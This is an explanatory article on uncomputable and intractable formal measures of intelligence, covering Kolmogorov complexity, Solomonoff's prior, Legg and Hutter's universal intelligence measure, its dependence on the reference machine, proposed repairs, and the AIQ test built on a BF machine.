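# Uncomputable and intractable formal measures of intelligence and agency

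## Agents, programs and what cannot be computed

A formal measure of intelligence or agency is a mathematical rule that assigns a number to a system, such as a person, an animal or a piece of software. Intelligence measures rate how well the system achieves goals, while agency measures rate how far it makes sense to treat the system as pursuing a goal at all. The best known example is the universal intelligence measure, which the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007. AIXI, a purely theoretical agent that Hutter had defined some years earlier, scores highest on it.

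Many formal measures of intelligence and agency are defined exactly, but computers either cannot evaluate them at all or cannot do so in a reasonable time. Anyone who wants a number has to compute a substitute, which may not behave like the original. Telling whether it does takes a few ideas from computer science.

### Actions, observations and rewards

Most of the measures start from a model used in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. An agent and an environment take turns: the agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward, which is a number indicating how well the agent is doing.

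Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, illustrate this with a Two Coins Game. In each round, the player guesses how many heads two tossed 50-cent coins will show, and wins both coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is $1 or $0. With fair coins, the best player always guesses 1, because one head comes up in half of all rounds and each of the other results in a quarter. If the coins are strongly biased, a player who keeps count will eventually notice and change their guess.

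Formally, the agent is a policy, π, a rule that takes the whole history so far and returns the next action or a probability for each possible action. The environment, μ, is a rule that takes the history and the latest action and returns a probability for each possible observation and reward. Neither definition restricts how the agent or environment works internally. Legg and Hutter allow π to be an algorithm or a human pushing buttons on a keyboard. The policy's score in one environment is its expected total reward, meaning the average over all possible random outcomes.

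Almost any game or task fits this frame, so there are infinitely many environments. A measure that combines scores from all of them cannot weight them equally, and usually gives simpler ones more weight. This requires a way to quantify simplicity.

### The length of the shortest program

A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory. A *universal* Turing machine can run the programs of every other Turing machine, much as a laptop can emulate an old games console. Picking a universal machine as the reference machine amounts to picking a programming language.

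Consider two strings of 32 digits:

    01010101010101010101010101010101
    11010001101110100101100011100100

The instruction "print 01 sixteen times" produces the first string. For the second, it is hard to do better than a program that contains the whole string and prints it. At 32 digits the two programs might not differ much in length. If both strings had a million digits, the first program would be barely longer, since only the count changes, while the second would need about a million bits.

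The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x on the reference machine and then halts. It cannot exceed the length of x by more than a small constant, because a program can always contain the whole string and print it. Most strings have no program much shorter than this, because there are too few short programs. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the standard result that at least a fraction 1 − 2^-c of all n-bit strings have a complexity of n − c or more. With c = 10, fewer than one string in a thousand can be compressed by more than ten bits.

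A sequence can look patternless and still have very low Kolmogorov complexity. The first billion digits of π are an example, because a short program can print them. In *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg (2008) compares a program that prints the digits of π with a one-line program that prints 1s forever. He says the π program is at least ten times as long, which is still very short.

### Why no program computes K

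Suppose a 10,000-bit program takes any string and returns its K. A second program could use it to go through all strings in order of length, compute K for each, and print the first one whose K is greater than one million. Such a string must exist, because only finitely many programs have a million bits or fewer.

The second program contains the first (10,000 bits), a loop (say 1,000 bits) and the number one million, which takes 20 bits to write in binary, so it is about 11,000 bits long. Yet it prints a string that it selected because no program of a million bits or fewer can print it. This is a contradiction, so the first program cannot exist. Making the first program longer does not avoid the contradiction. Writing down a threshold n takes only about log₂ n bits, so a large enough threshold always exceeds the length of the second program. The argument is related to the Berry paradox, which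 concerns "the smallest positive integer not definable in under sixty letters", a phrase that itself has fewer than sixty letters.

Andrey Kolmogorov asserted the result in 1965 without proving it. Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, formally proves the stronger result that, for a close variant of K, no program can return the correct value for every string in an infinite set, even if it may return nothing for all other strings. The proof does not rule out finding the values for particular strings.

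K(x) can be approximated from above by running every program up to about the length of x for a limited number of steps, recording the length of the shortest one that prints x, and repeating with more steps. The estimate never rises, and it equals K(x) after finitely many rounds, but there is no general way to tell when this has happened. A shorter program may still be running, and Turing proved that no general method can determine whether such a program will eventually stop or run forever (the halting problem). *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) recounts Gregory Chaitin's theorem from the early 1970s that a formal system whose theorems are all true cannot prove that any string has a complexity much greater than the system's own. So although nearly all long strings are close to incompressible, such a system cannot prove this of any particular string past a certain length.

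### What changes with the reference machine

K depends on the choice of reference machine, but the effect is bounded. If machine B can run a 500-bit interpreter for machine A, then B can print anything A can print, using a program 500 bits longer. An interpreter in the other direction gives a similar bound. Values of K on the two machines therefore differ by at most a constant that is the same for every string, a result known as the invariance theorem. Kolmogorov found this reassuring and remarked that on "reasonable" machines the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* is for practical purposes unique.

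An uncertainty of 500 bits is negligible for *War and Peace*, which runs to millions of characters. For an object that a 30-bit program can describe, it is far larger than the quantity being measured, and changing the machine can reverse the order of two such objects. The problem is worse when each object gets the weight 2^-K, as in the universal intelligence measure, because a shift of ten bits in K changes the weight by a factor of about a thousand. Vitányi raises a related objection to a popular method that estimates K for short strings from how often small Turing machines print them. The K values are probably below 20 bits, but the theorem behind the method holds only up to a constant, which Vitányi reckons to be much larger than 100 bits.

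### A prior that anyone can sample and no one can calculate

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff used programs to define a probability for every string. Feed a universal machine with random bits, as if from a fair coin, and ask how likely it is that the output begins with x. Any particular program of length l turns up with probability 2^-l, so the answer is a sum over all the programs whose output begins with x:

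M(x) = Σ 2^-l(p)

The machine must be one on which no valid program is the beginning of another, so that these probabilities never add up to more than 1. M, the universal prior, is a numerical form of Occam's razor because it gives a high probability to a string with a short program. It agrees to within a constant factor with a prior built from weights of 2^-K.

It is easy to sample from this prior by tossing a coin for each bit of a program until the program is complete, then running it. This produces short programs more often without anyone having to know K or M. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) draws its test environments this way. Calculating M(x) is harder because it requires knowing about all the programs, including those that have not yet printed x but might. One can run the programs in parallel and add 2^-l each time one prints x. The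 total rises towards M(x), but there is no way to tell how much is missing. The halting problem affects sampling too. Legg and Veness had to discard programs that ran past a time limit, so their sample came from a somewhat different distribution.

Leike and Hutter (2015) give a short proof in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that no program can compute M. If one could, another program could use it to write a sequence that always continues with a digit to which M gives a probability of at most one half. Each step would then at least halve the probability of the sequence so far, driving it towards zero. This contradicts the fact that, for any sequence a program can write, the probability under M stays above some fixed positive number.

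### Uncomputable, limit computable, intractable, underspecified

People say of all sorts of definitions that they "cannot be computed", and they may mean quite different things.

A quantity is uncomputable, in the strict sense, if no program can output its value to any requested precision for every input. K and M are both uncomputable, however fast the hardware. But both are limit computable, which means a program can produce a series of guesses that converges to the true value, without indicating how close the current guess is. Leike and Hutter compare such a program to an "anytime algorithm", which one can stop at any moment for a preliminary answer. Removing the contribution of programs that print only finitely many digits from the universal prior gives a quantity that, for some reference machines, is not even limit computable. A program would need a halting oracle, an imaginary device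 that answers the halting problem, to converge on the resulting quantity.

Chess, by contrast, is computable but intractable. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *On the Computability of AIXI* that unlimited computing power would make the game trivial, because a program could search every line of play to the end. Such a program is easy to write but would never finish on any real machine. Better hardware and algorithms do help with intractable problems, if only by allowing a deeper partial search. A definition can be both uncomputable and intractable. Legg and Hutter note that AIXI's calculations would remain infeasible in practice even if Kolmogorov complexity, K, were computable.

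A definition is underspecified when its value depends on a choice that the definition leaves open. Legg and Hutter describe one agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round, and another that explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per round. The first agent leads by 90 to 36 after 100 rounds but trails by 900 to 936 after 1,000. Which agent is better depends on how much weight later rewards get, and even an infinitely fast computer could not settle that. The reference machine is another such choice, and Legg and Veness concede that no universal machine is the canonical one. The invariance theorem limits how much this choice can change K, but *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that there can be no such theorem for AIXI.

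### Charging for time

The source of the trouble with K is that a program may run for any length of time at no cost. Leonid Levin's Kt complexity puts a price on time. It adds the logarithm of a program's running time t(p) to its length, and then takes the smallest total:

Kt(x) = min { l(p) + log₂ t(p) }, over all programs p that print x

Doubling a program's running time adds one bit to its score, so a million steps add about 20. This small penalty is enough to make the search finite. The program that simply quotes x gives an initial upper bound of B bits. Any program that beats it must be shorter than B bits and finish within 2^B steps. Running every program shorter than B bits for 2^B steps therefore finds the best one and gives Kt exactly, without waiting for programs that may never halt. The search still takes time exponential in B, so Kt is computable but intractable for most strings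 of non-trivial length.

The gap between Kt and K can be arbitrarily large. If it never exceeded, say, 1,000 bits, then Kt minus 1,000 would be a computable lower bound on K, and the argument about the 11,000-bit program would work again with that bound in place of K. The gap is widest for strings whose short programs take an enormous time to run.

Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, applied the same idea to probabilities. A speed prior gives low probability to strings that no program can produce efficiently. A simple way to build one is to divide each program's weight, 2^-l, by its running time. Filan, Leike and Hutter (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, showed that their own variant can still predict sequences from any source whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's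 length. The variant is computable, but only in doubly exponential time, which grows like 2^(2^n), a number with 309 digits when n = 10.

In practice, researchers use neither of these. They estimate K by running the data through a file compressor and measuring the size of the compressed file. Vitányi, who has used this method, acknowledges that it assumes natural data contain mainly the sort of regularity that a good compressor finds.

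### Reliability and validity

Psychologists have long judged tests of a quantity they cannot observe directly, and two of their checks apply to every approximation of this kind. The first is reliability, which is whether a test gives about the same score when it is repeated or when some arbitrary setting changes. Legg and Hutter mention the usual threats to reliability: short tests are noisy, people improve with practice, and examiners introduce biases. For a machine, the arbitrary settings include the reference machine, the time limit and the sample of programs.

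A test is valid if its scores track the property it is supposed to measure, and the evidence for this has to come from outside the test. Alfred Binet's 1905 test, the first modern intelligence test, became accepted partly because it predicted how well children did at school. The right outside evidence is less obvious for other kinds of system. Legg and Hutter observe that if the standard for animals were number of offspring, bacteria might rank as the most intelligent life on Earth.

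A test can give the same result every time and still be wrong. An ordinary file compressor given a billion binary digits of π will always produce an output of close to a billion bits. But the Kolmogorov complexity of those digits is at most the length of a short program that generates them, plus the few bits needed to specify where to stop. The error is obvious here because mathematicians know such a program. For most strings and most environments, nobody has a true value to compare with the estimate.

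## The universal intelligence measure of Legg and Hutter

### From seventy definitions to one sentence

Before writing any mathematics, Legg and Hutter collected other people's definitions of intelligence, more than 70 of them according to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026). Their 2007 paper draws mainly on ten, all from psychology. Binet wrote of "the faculty of adapting oneself to circumstances". W. F. Dearborn called intelligence the capacity to learn or to profit by experience, and W. V. Bingham called it the ability to solve new problems. Robert Sternberg defines it as skill in achieving whatever you want in life, whether that is getting good grades or playing basketball well.

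Legg and Hutter looked for what these definitions have in common. Each describes an individual dealing with an environment or problem. Words like "profit" and "success" imply a goal, although the definitions don't specify which one. The emphasis on learning and new situations implies that the individual does not know the environment beforehand. They combined these features into one sentence, which defines intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

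This definition lists no mental abilities. Legg and Hutter regard intelligence as the effect of abilities such as reasoning and planning, and allow that a machine might get the same effect from abilities that humans lack. They also leave out efficiency, which some researchers consider essential. Pei Wang, for instance, defines intelligence as adapting to an environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources. Legg and Hutter reply that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call the rat more intelligent for doing so with a smaller brain. *On the universal definition of intelligence* ranks their definition among the closest to a consensus that covers both humans and machines.

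### What each term means

The formula turns the sentence into a number:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^-K(μ) × V(π, μ), over all environments μ

V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of agent π in environment μ. The measure uses reward to represent the goal because a tester cannot explain a task to an arbitrary machine, just as a trainer cannot explain a trick to a dog. The tester instead rewards the right behaviour, and the agent has to work out which behaviour that is.

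Adding up rewards requires a rule for weighing early rewards against late ones. The usual rule in reinforcement learning multiplies each reward by a fixed factor for every round of delay. With a factor of 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts as about 0.42 after ten rounds and 0.004 after a hundred. The agent then has no reason to plan much more than 20 rounds ahead. Legg and Hutter reject this rule because any fixed horizon is too short for some task. Looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. Instead, they allow only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. An environment might give a reward of 1/2 for the first correct answer, 1/4 for the second, 1/8 for the third and so on. The balance between early and late rewards therefore depends on the environment, and V always lies between 0 and 1.

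Critics pointed out that real life has no such cap on rewards. Legg and Hutter answer that rewards do not come from the universe. Strictly, a separate goal system should observe the state of the world and reward the agent, and the cap would be part of that system. They include the goal system in the environment for convenience.

The sum covers every environment whose probabilities a program can calculate. This includes games of chance, since a program can calculate the odds of a coin toss without being able to predict the result. It excludes environments with no finite description, which nobody could run as a test and most of which have no structure to learn. Legg and Hutter add that no known law of physics falls outside this class.

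Legg and Hutter justify the weight 2^-K(μ), which favours environments with short programs, by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. When an intelligence test asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, the accepted answer is 10, even though the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. Because simple environments have more weight, an agent scores higher on average if it assumes that patterns are simple.

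Following Occam's razor does not always lead to the best outcome. In one of their examples, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. Answering "Yes" wins the note in each of the first 12 rounds, but in the 13th it gets the player shot. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might answer "No" and survive. Legg and Hutter still count "Yes" as the intelligent answer, since the evidence favoured it. Because Υ averages over all environments, luck in a strange one adds little to an agent's score.

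Complexity is also different from difficulty. A complex environment is easy if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does. The rules of Go fit in a short program, but few people play the game well.

Since the weights add up to at most 1, Υ itself also lies between 0 and 1.

### How simple agents rank

Legg and Hutter used informal arguments instead of calculations to judge how various agents would score under the formula. An agent that acts at random scores low because it misses even the simplest regularities. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, also scores low. It plays chess very well, but it is useless in every other environment, and chess carries little weight because it is fairly complex.

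A basic learner does better than either. It keeps a table of which action brought the most reward after each observation, then takes the best action according to the table 90% of the time and a random action otherwise. Many environments have some structure it can use. But it fails in an environment that gives reward only when the agent's action differs from its previous one, because the table does not include past actions. An agent whose table covers the last two rounds succeeds there and can adapt to anything the basic learner can adapt to, so it ranks higher.

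Neither of these agents plans ahead. Suppose an agent at the foot of a playground slide can rest for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for sixteen times the reward of resting in that round. An agent that considers only the next reward rests forever, except for occasional random climbs. An agent that adds up the next two rewards climbs, and ranks higher still.

AIXI, which weighs every computable environment by how well it fits the history so far, has the highest score. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses it as the upper end of a hypothetical scale that runs through human-level AI and superintelligence. No one knows how humans would score on the measure, but Legg and Hutter suspect that people might do worse than some learning algorithms, because much of the brain specialises in handling input from human senses.

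The ranking is weaker evidence than it seems, though it looks sensible. It relies on claims qualified by phrases like "in general" and "for almost all environments", and whether those claims imply a higher Υ depends on which environments have the most weight.

### Why nobody can calculate the score

One obstacle is K, which is uncomputable, so nobody can work out the exact weights.

Another obstacle is that there are infinitely many environments. The weights have a finite total, so some finite set of environments always determines all but a small part of the score. But finding out how large that set must be requires knowing how much weight remains outside it, which again depends on K.

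The last is the unlimited future. Even in a single environment, an agent that has received no reward after a million rounds may still receive the full reward later. Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, describe an environment that shows how serious this problem can be. It first gives the agent a reward of 0.01 and waits for the agent to type in a program. It then gives a reward of −0.51 and runs the program, giving no further reward until the program stops, when it gives a reward of 1. The agent's total is +0.50 if the program eventually stops and −0.50 if it runs forever. Anyone who could calculate the total for every agent could therefore solve the halting problem. (Legg and Hutter do not allow negative rewards, but the same argument works with totals of 1 and 0.) Having access to the values of K would not help here.

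Legg and Hutter's own suggestion was to sample environments at random and average the results, which Legg and Veness later did.

### One ranking, two reference machines

A small example shows how the choice of reference machine affects Υ. Suppose there are only two environments. Agent A earns 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second, while agent B earns 0.2 and 0.9. On one machine, the environments have complexities of 2 and 4 bits, so their weights are 0.25 and 0.0625.

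A scores 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.0625 × 0.1 = 0.231. B scores 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.0625 × 0.9 = 0.106. On another machine the complexities might be the other way round:

| | First environment 2 bits, second 4 bits | First environment 4 bits, second 2 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.231 | 0.081 |
| Agent B | 0.106 | 0.238 |

A is more than twice as intelligent as B on one machine, and B is almost three times as intelligent as A on the other, even though neither agent has changed. Switching machines shifted each complexity by only two bits, although the invariance theorem allows shifts of hundreds. Even a one-bit shift is enough to reverse the ranking here, since A leads when the first environment has the shorter program and B leads otherwise.

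The example does not depend on picking two peculiar agents. As part of another proof, Leike and Hutter show how to build an environment that favours any given policy over another, provided the two make different choices at some point. The environment replays the history up to that point, then gives full reward forever if the policy makes the favoured choice and no reward otherwise. Such an environment exists for either policy, so neither is better in every environment. Reversing a ranking only requires a machine on which the environment favouring the lower-ranked policy has a short program.

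### Hibbard on bias and free lunches

Bill Hibbard's *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2008) shows that such a machine always exists. The construction starts from an ordinary universal machine and any chosen environment. On the new machine, the one-bit program "1" produces the chosen environment, which therefore gets a weight of one half. Every program for the ordinary machine still works, but only with a run of zeros in front. With eleven zeros, all other environments together weigh less than 0.001, so every agent's score is half its reward in the chosen environment, to within 0.001. If that environment is chess, Deep Blue moves from the bottom of Legg and Hutter's ranking to near the top.

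Legg and Hutter had already warned that changing the machine could change the relative intelligence of agents. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple, and thought that the order of their simple agents was not very sensitive to "natural" choices of machine. Legg and Veness, writing after Hibbard, called the dependence perhaps the most worrying potential problem with the measure. They accepted that bad machines exist, but reported that their sampled scores put agents in a sensible order on the first machine they tried, and that minor modifications to it made no qualitative difference. This is mildly reassuring, though they note that it is one data point. Hibbard repeated the bias result in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), and mentioned having the fewest states as a possible criterion for choosing the universal machine.

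Giving every environment the same weight does not solve the problem for a large class of finite environments, because Hibbard also proved that every agent then gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards. The environments in this class are machines with a fixed number of states that never return to a state they have left. His result is a version for agents of David Wolpert and William Macready's "no free lunch" theorem, which is roughly that all optimisation methods do equally well when averaged over all possible problems.

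The proof pairs each environment in the set with another that differs only in the reward for one action in one state. Such a partner exists in the set for any choice of state and action. Since the state never recurs, the agent reaches it with the same experience in both environments and cannot tell which one it is in. Any gain in one is therefore matched by an equal loss in the other. Hibbard argues that the physical universe satisfies the no-return condition, contrived as it may seem, because some irreversible process is always going on somewhere.

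Legg and Hutter had answered an earlier no-free-lunch objection, from Bruce Edmonds, by pointing out that Υ does not weight environments equally. This is a good answer, and Hibbard's theorem supports it, because without unequal weights there would be nothing to measure. But it also means that any useful measure of this kind is biased, so its particular bias needs a defence. Hibbard questions whether Occam's razor can provide one. The razor favours short programs as answers, as when someone is guessing the rule behind a sequence, but the programs in Υ are the questions, and longer programs can pose harder questions, which arguably deserve more weight. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from economics. It endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments, but not the appeal to Occam's razor.

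Hibbard proposed writing the environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical variables, and setting both a minimum and a maximum program length. The minimum stops a few tiny programs from dominating. The numerical variables bias the sample towards worlds like ours, in which similar situations tend to have similar outcomes. This deliberate bias towards physics is easier to defend than an accidental one, but the proposal still requires a choice of language.

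### Dogmatic priors

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter looked at how wrong the scores can be. Their measure is the same as the 2007 paper's, except that it uses a slightly wider class of environments and discounts later rewards.

They first note that no policy can score exactly 0 or exactly 1, because one computable environment always gives the maximum reward ("heaven") and another never gives any ("hell"). The range between the best and worst possible scores may also contain large gaps. Suppose an environment with a weight of 0.999 sends the agent to heaven or hell according to its first action. Every policy then scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending on whether that one action was lucky.

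Legg and Hutter also show that computable policies can come arbitrarily close to any score that a policy can reach, including AIXI's. A huge table of AIXI's first actions is enough, because discounting makes the later ones almost irrelevant. The table resembles the machine in the philosopher Ned Block's thought experiment, which converses perfectly by looking up every reply. Legg and Hutter responded to Block that they do not care what is inside a machine that works. Anyone who finds this unsatisfying will also dislike their measure, because a lookup table can score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

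The dogmatic prior is more damaging. It can be built around any computable policy, such as "do nothing". It puts about half of the total weight on an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives no further reward once the agent does anything else. The weight of every other environment is scaled down to a thousandth or less. Doing nothing then scores close to the maximum.

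An AIXI that uses these weights as its prior will also do nothing, unless it already expects very little reward. As long as it does nothing, the trap looks exactly like a normal world, so it never sees evidence against the trap. Under another machine's weights, such an AIXI can score close to the lowest possible value. Conversely, for any given AIXI there are weights under which it scores almost 0, while policies that begin with a different action score almost 1. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is entirely subjective without a natural machine, and that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

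Requiring that the new machine and a trusted one can each run the other's programs with only a short interpreter would not reliably exclude such machines, because Leike and Hutter calculated that both interpreters can be short. With everything else scaled down by about a thousand, the dogmatic machine needs only about 10 extra bits to run ordinary programs. The interpreter that lets the trusted machine run the dogmatic machine's programs has to include a description of the favoured policy, which is very short for "do nothing". The requirement also leaves open which machine to trust.

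The standard defence of Solomonoff's prior, that the choice of machine eventually stops mattering, does not work for Υ. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) describes both the problem and the defence. On a "natural" machine, a string of zeros is simpler than zeros followed by ones, and on a "gruesome" machine the reverse is true, so the two lead to different predictions after only zeros have been seen. Defenders reply that all such priors converge on the same predictions as data accumulate. This is true for prediction, because each new digit corrects the predictor whatever it guessed. But the weights in Υ are fixed before the agent acts, and nothing it observes changes them. An agent that never explores also fails to collect the data that would correct it.

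Even for prediction, the constants can be large. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves that the performance guarantee for a predictor keeps the same form when the predictor is trained under one machine and tested under another. But the training error in the guarantee can grow by a factor of 4^c, where c is the number of bits by which the machines may differ. If c is 10, the factor is about a million.

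### Do simple environments decide everything?

Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, raises a problem that would remain even if everyone agreed on a machine. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on its performance in the rest. The figure of 100 is only illustrative, since one can build a machine with no programs that short. But Hibbard had already made the general point that, for every machine, a finite number of environments determines all but an arbitrarily small part of the score.

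Some concentration of this kind is unavoidable, because infinitely many positive weights can have a finite total only if they shrink towards zero. Legg and Hutter would add that the purpose of the weights is to favour simple environments. A short program can also define a hard task, such as Go. Still, "a wide range of environments" suggests a broader test than one in which a limited set of short programs determines nearly all of the score. Hibbard notes the further distortion that a lucky early move in a very simple environment may count for more than skilled play in a difficult one.

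### Attempts at repair

The most direct repair would be to find a natural reference machine. Markus Müller tried to do this by having universal machines simulate one another, with probabilities that depend on how short the interpreters are. Machines that turned up more often in the long run would count as simple. Leike and Hutter call the attempt remarkable but unsuccessful, because the required long-run distribution does not exist. Averaging over all universal machines does not remove the choice either. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that averaging produces the same class of priors as using single machines, so the choice of weights matters just as the choice of machine did. It offers this result as a partial answer to the problem of natural machines.

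Alexander and Hutter propose a more modest requirement, that the universal machine be symmetric. They allow rewards between −1 and 1 and give every environment a mirror image, in which rewards become punishments and vice versa. A machine is symmetric if each environment has the same complexity as its mirror image. One can build such a machine from any universal machine by requiring each program to begin with a keyword, POS or NEG, that determines whether the rewards are flipped.

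On a symmetric machine, if one agent seeks punishment exactly as another seeks reward, their scores are equal in size and opposite in sign. Any agent that ignores rewards scores exactly 0, because its reward in each environment cancels its reward in the mirror image. This includes the agent that does nothing, so no choice of symmetric machine can put it above the midpoint of the scale. But the same construction works on any universal machine, including a rigged one. Alexander and Hutter themselves describe a symmetric machine on which one environment and its mirror image dominate the score, so symmetry does not remove Hibbard's bias.

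An agent with a very negative score may be as capable as one with a very positive score, just as someone who gets every answer wrong in a true-or-false test must know as much as someone who gets them all right. Alexander and Hutter therefore consider ignoring the minus sign. They end up treating the signed score as a measure of performance and the unsigned score as an equally valid measure of the ability to push rewards to either extreme.

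Another approach is to supply knowledge in advance. In *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007), Hutter suggests measuring complexity relative to everything we already know, or putting that knowledge in front of the data. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) takes this to its limit by placing all scientific knowledge before the sequence. Every sequence is then long, so the choice of machine hardly affects the prediction of what comes next. The equivalent for an agent would be extensive training before the test. This could correct the agent's bad prior, but the examiner's weights would not change unless the examiner also measured complexity relative to human knowledge. The measure would then lose some of the independence from human culture that Legg and Hutter wanted. *Extending Universal Intelligence Models with Formal Notion of Representation* (2013)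 treats this as acceptable, and the choice of machine as a useful place to put prior information. Peter Sunehag and Hutter took a similar approach, according to *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), starting with one machine and building others on which highly useful programs are short.

Alexander's alternative is to judge only which of two agents is more intelligent, without giving either a number. Each environment counts as one vote for the agent that earns more reward in it. The size of the win does not matter, since multiplying all the rewards in an environment by 10,000 gives essentially the same environment. In the two-environment example, A and B would tie with one vote each.

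Because infinitely many votes cannot simply be counted, Alexander uses an ultrafilter, a mathematical object that specifies which blocs of voters win. For any bloc, either it or the bloc of all remaining voters wins, but not both. Adding voters to a winning bloc never makes it lose, and the voters common to two winning blocs also form a winning bloc. Some ultrafilters let no single environment decide every comparison. The resulting comparisons never form a cycle. Alexander also proved results about "teams", such as one that acts as one member if the first observation is an even number and as the other if it is odd. Replacing both members with more intelligent ones always gives a more intelligent team.

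Alexander's ultrafilter method covers only agents and environments without randomness. Logicians have proved that dictator-free ultrafilters exist, but also that nobody can exhibit one, so the method cannot settle concrete comparisons in general. Alexander concedes that Υ is more tractable. Different ultrafilters can also rank the same two agents differently, so the method replaces an arbitrary choice of machine with an arbitrary choice of ultrafilter.

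Alexander also proved that no single environment without randomness can serve as a good test, because for any agent there is another that makes the same moves while ignoring everything it observes, and so earns the same reward. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) proves that for each measure in a large class there is one environment with randomness, a weighted mixture of all the others, in which every agent's expected reward equals its score.

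Some researchers accept the dependence on the choice of machine. Alexander and Hutter suggest that it could be a feature, because there are many kinds of intelligence. Chess intelligence, for example, could be measured with a machine on which chess environments are easy to program. This uses Hibbard's construction for a legitimate purpose, but it gives up the idea of one universal scale. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes, for prediction, that people agree on a "Schelling point" machine, meaning one that everybody would expect everybody else to pick. Such a convention would make scores comparable, as an agreed unit of length does for distances, but it would not make the chosen machine more correct than the others.

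No repair is generally accepted, and the problem still arises when people measure real systems. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) compares language models with an ideal predictor defined by a particular machine. It warns that the scores and most of the model rankings are relative to that machine, especially where the descriptions are only tens of bits long. Some patterns, such as most models falling below the ideal, held when the weighting changed, but none of these checks used a second machine.

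## The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

In 2011, Legg and Veness turned Υ into a test that runs on ordinary computers, called it the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), and published the code. Like modern IQ, AIQ isn't a quotient, but they expected people to recognise the name. It is the most direct attempt to put Legg and Hutter's formula into practice, because it samples environments from a universal machine and scores an agent only on the reward it earns in them.

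### Drawing environments at random

The test generates a random program, symbol by symbol, until it draws the symbol that marks the end. It then runs this program as an environment. If the program needs more than 1,000 steps of computation in any round, the test discards it. Otherwise the agent interacts with it for a fixed number of rounds, and the test records the reward. After N programs, the agent's score is the average:

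AIQ(π) = (1/N) × Σ V̂(π, p), over the N sampled programs p

Here V̂(π, p) is the reward the agent earned in a single run, which estimates the expected reward in Υ.

The formula has no weights because, as with the universal prior, random drawing already favours short programs, so nobody needs to compute K.

Sampling saves a great deal of computation. Legg and Veness mention that finding the complexity of one 15-symbol program for the C-test, an earlier test made of letter sequences, took more than two trillion program runs. The disadvantage is that the testers never learn how complex an environment is, because they know only the length of one program that produces it, and a shorter one may exist.

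### The BF machine

The reference machine runs a version of BF, a tiny programming language by Urban Müller. A BF program works on a tape of cells, each holding a number. Two of its eight instructions move along the tape, two raise or lower the number in the current cell, one reads an input, one writes an output, and a pair of brackets makes a loop. Legg and Veness wanted a language in which random strings of symbols are valid programs, so that programs are easy to sample.

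They also considered richer machines. One resembling the programming language Lisp would favour environments built from lists, and one resembling Prolog would favour logical rules. A machine with three-dimensional space and elementary physics would bring the test closer to the real world, but would be much harder to build.

In each round, the test puts the agent's actions on the input tape and runs the program. The first symbol the program writes is the reward and the next is the observation. In the standard version, each cell holds one of five symbols, so there are five possible actions and five possible rewards, which range from −100 to +100.

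Two short programs show how much the environments can differ. The program `,.` reads the agent's action and writes it as the reward. One of the five actions always earns +100, and an agent that tries them all will soon find it. The program `,%.` includes `%`, an instruction that Legg and Veness added to make some environments unpredictable. This program reads the action, replaces it with a random symbol and writes that symbol as the reward, so no agent can do better than chance.

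Before using the programs, Legg and Veness delete pointless code such as `+-`, which raises a number and lowers it again, and reject any program that lacks a read or a write instruction. If a program tries to write more output than the round requires, they end the round there. With this last rule, about 90% of programs stay within the time limit.

A random bit at the start of each program determines whether its rewards change sign, as keywords do in Alexander and Hutter's later symmetric machines. An agent that acts at random therefore has an AIQ of zero.

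### How AIQ differs from Υ

| | Υ | AIQ |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of an environment | 2^-K, from its shortest program | The chance of drawing any program that produces it |
| Environments covered | All computable ones with capped total reward | A finite sample of BF programs that pass the filters |
| Computing time per round | Unlimited | 1,000 steps |
| Length of a trial | Unlimited | A fixed number of rounds, up to 100,000 in the main tests |
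| Rewards | Total of at most 1 | Between −100 and +100 in each round, all counted equally |
| Performance | Expected reward | Reward in a single run |

A larger sample reduces the error from using a finite number of programs and a single run of each, but the other differences would remain even with infinitely many programs.

The time limit removes programs that never finish, but it also removes some slow ones that may pose harder problems. Legg and Veness saw no measurable effect when they raised the limit, so the limit probably made little difference for the agents they tested. They expect better hardware to allow higher limits in future.

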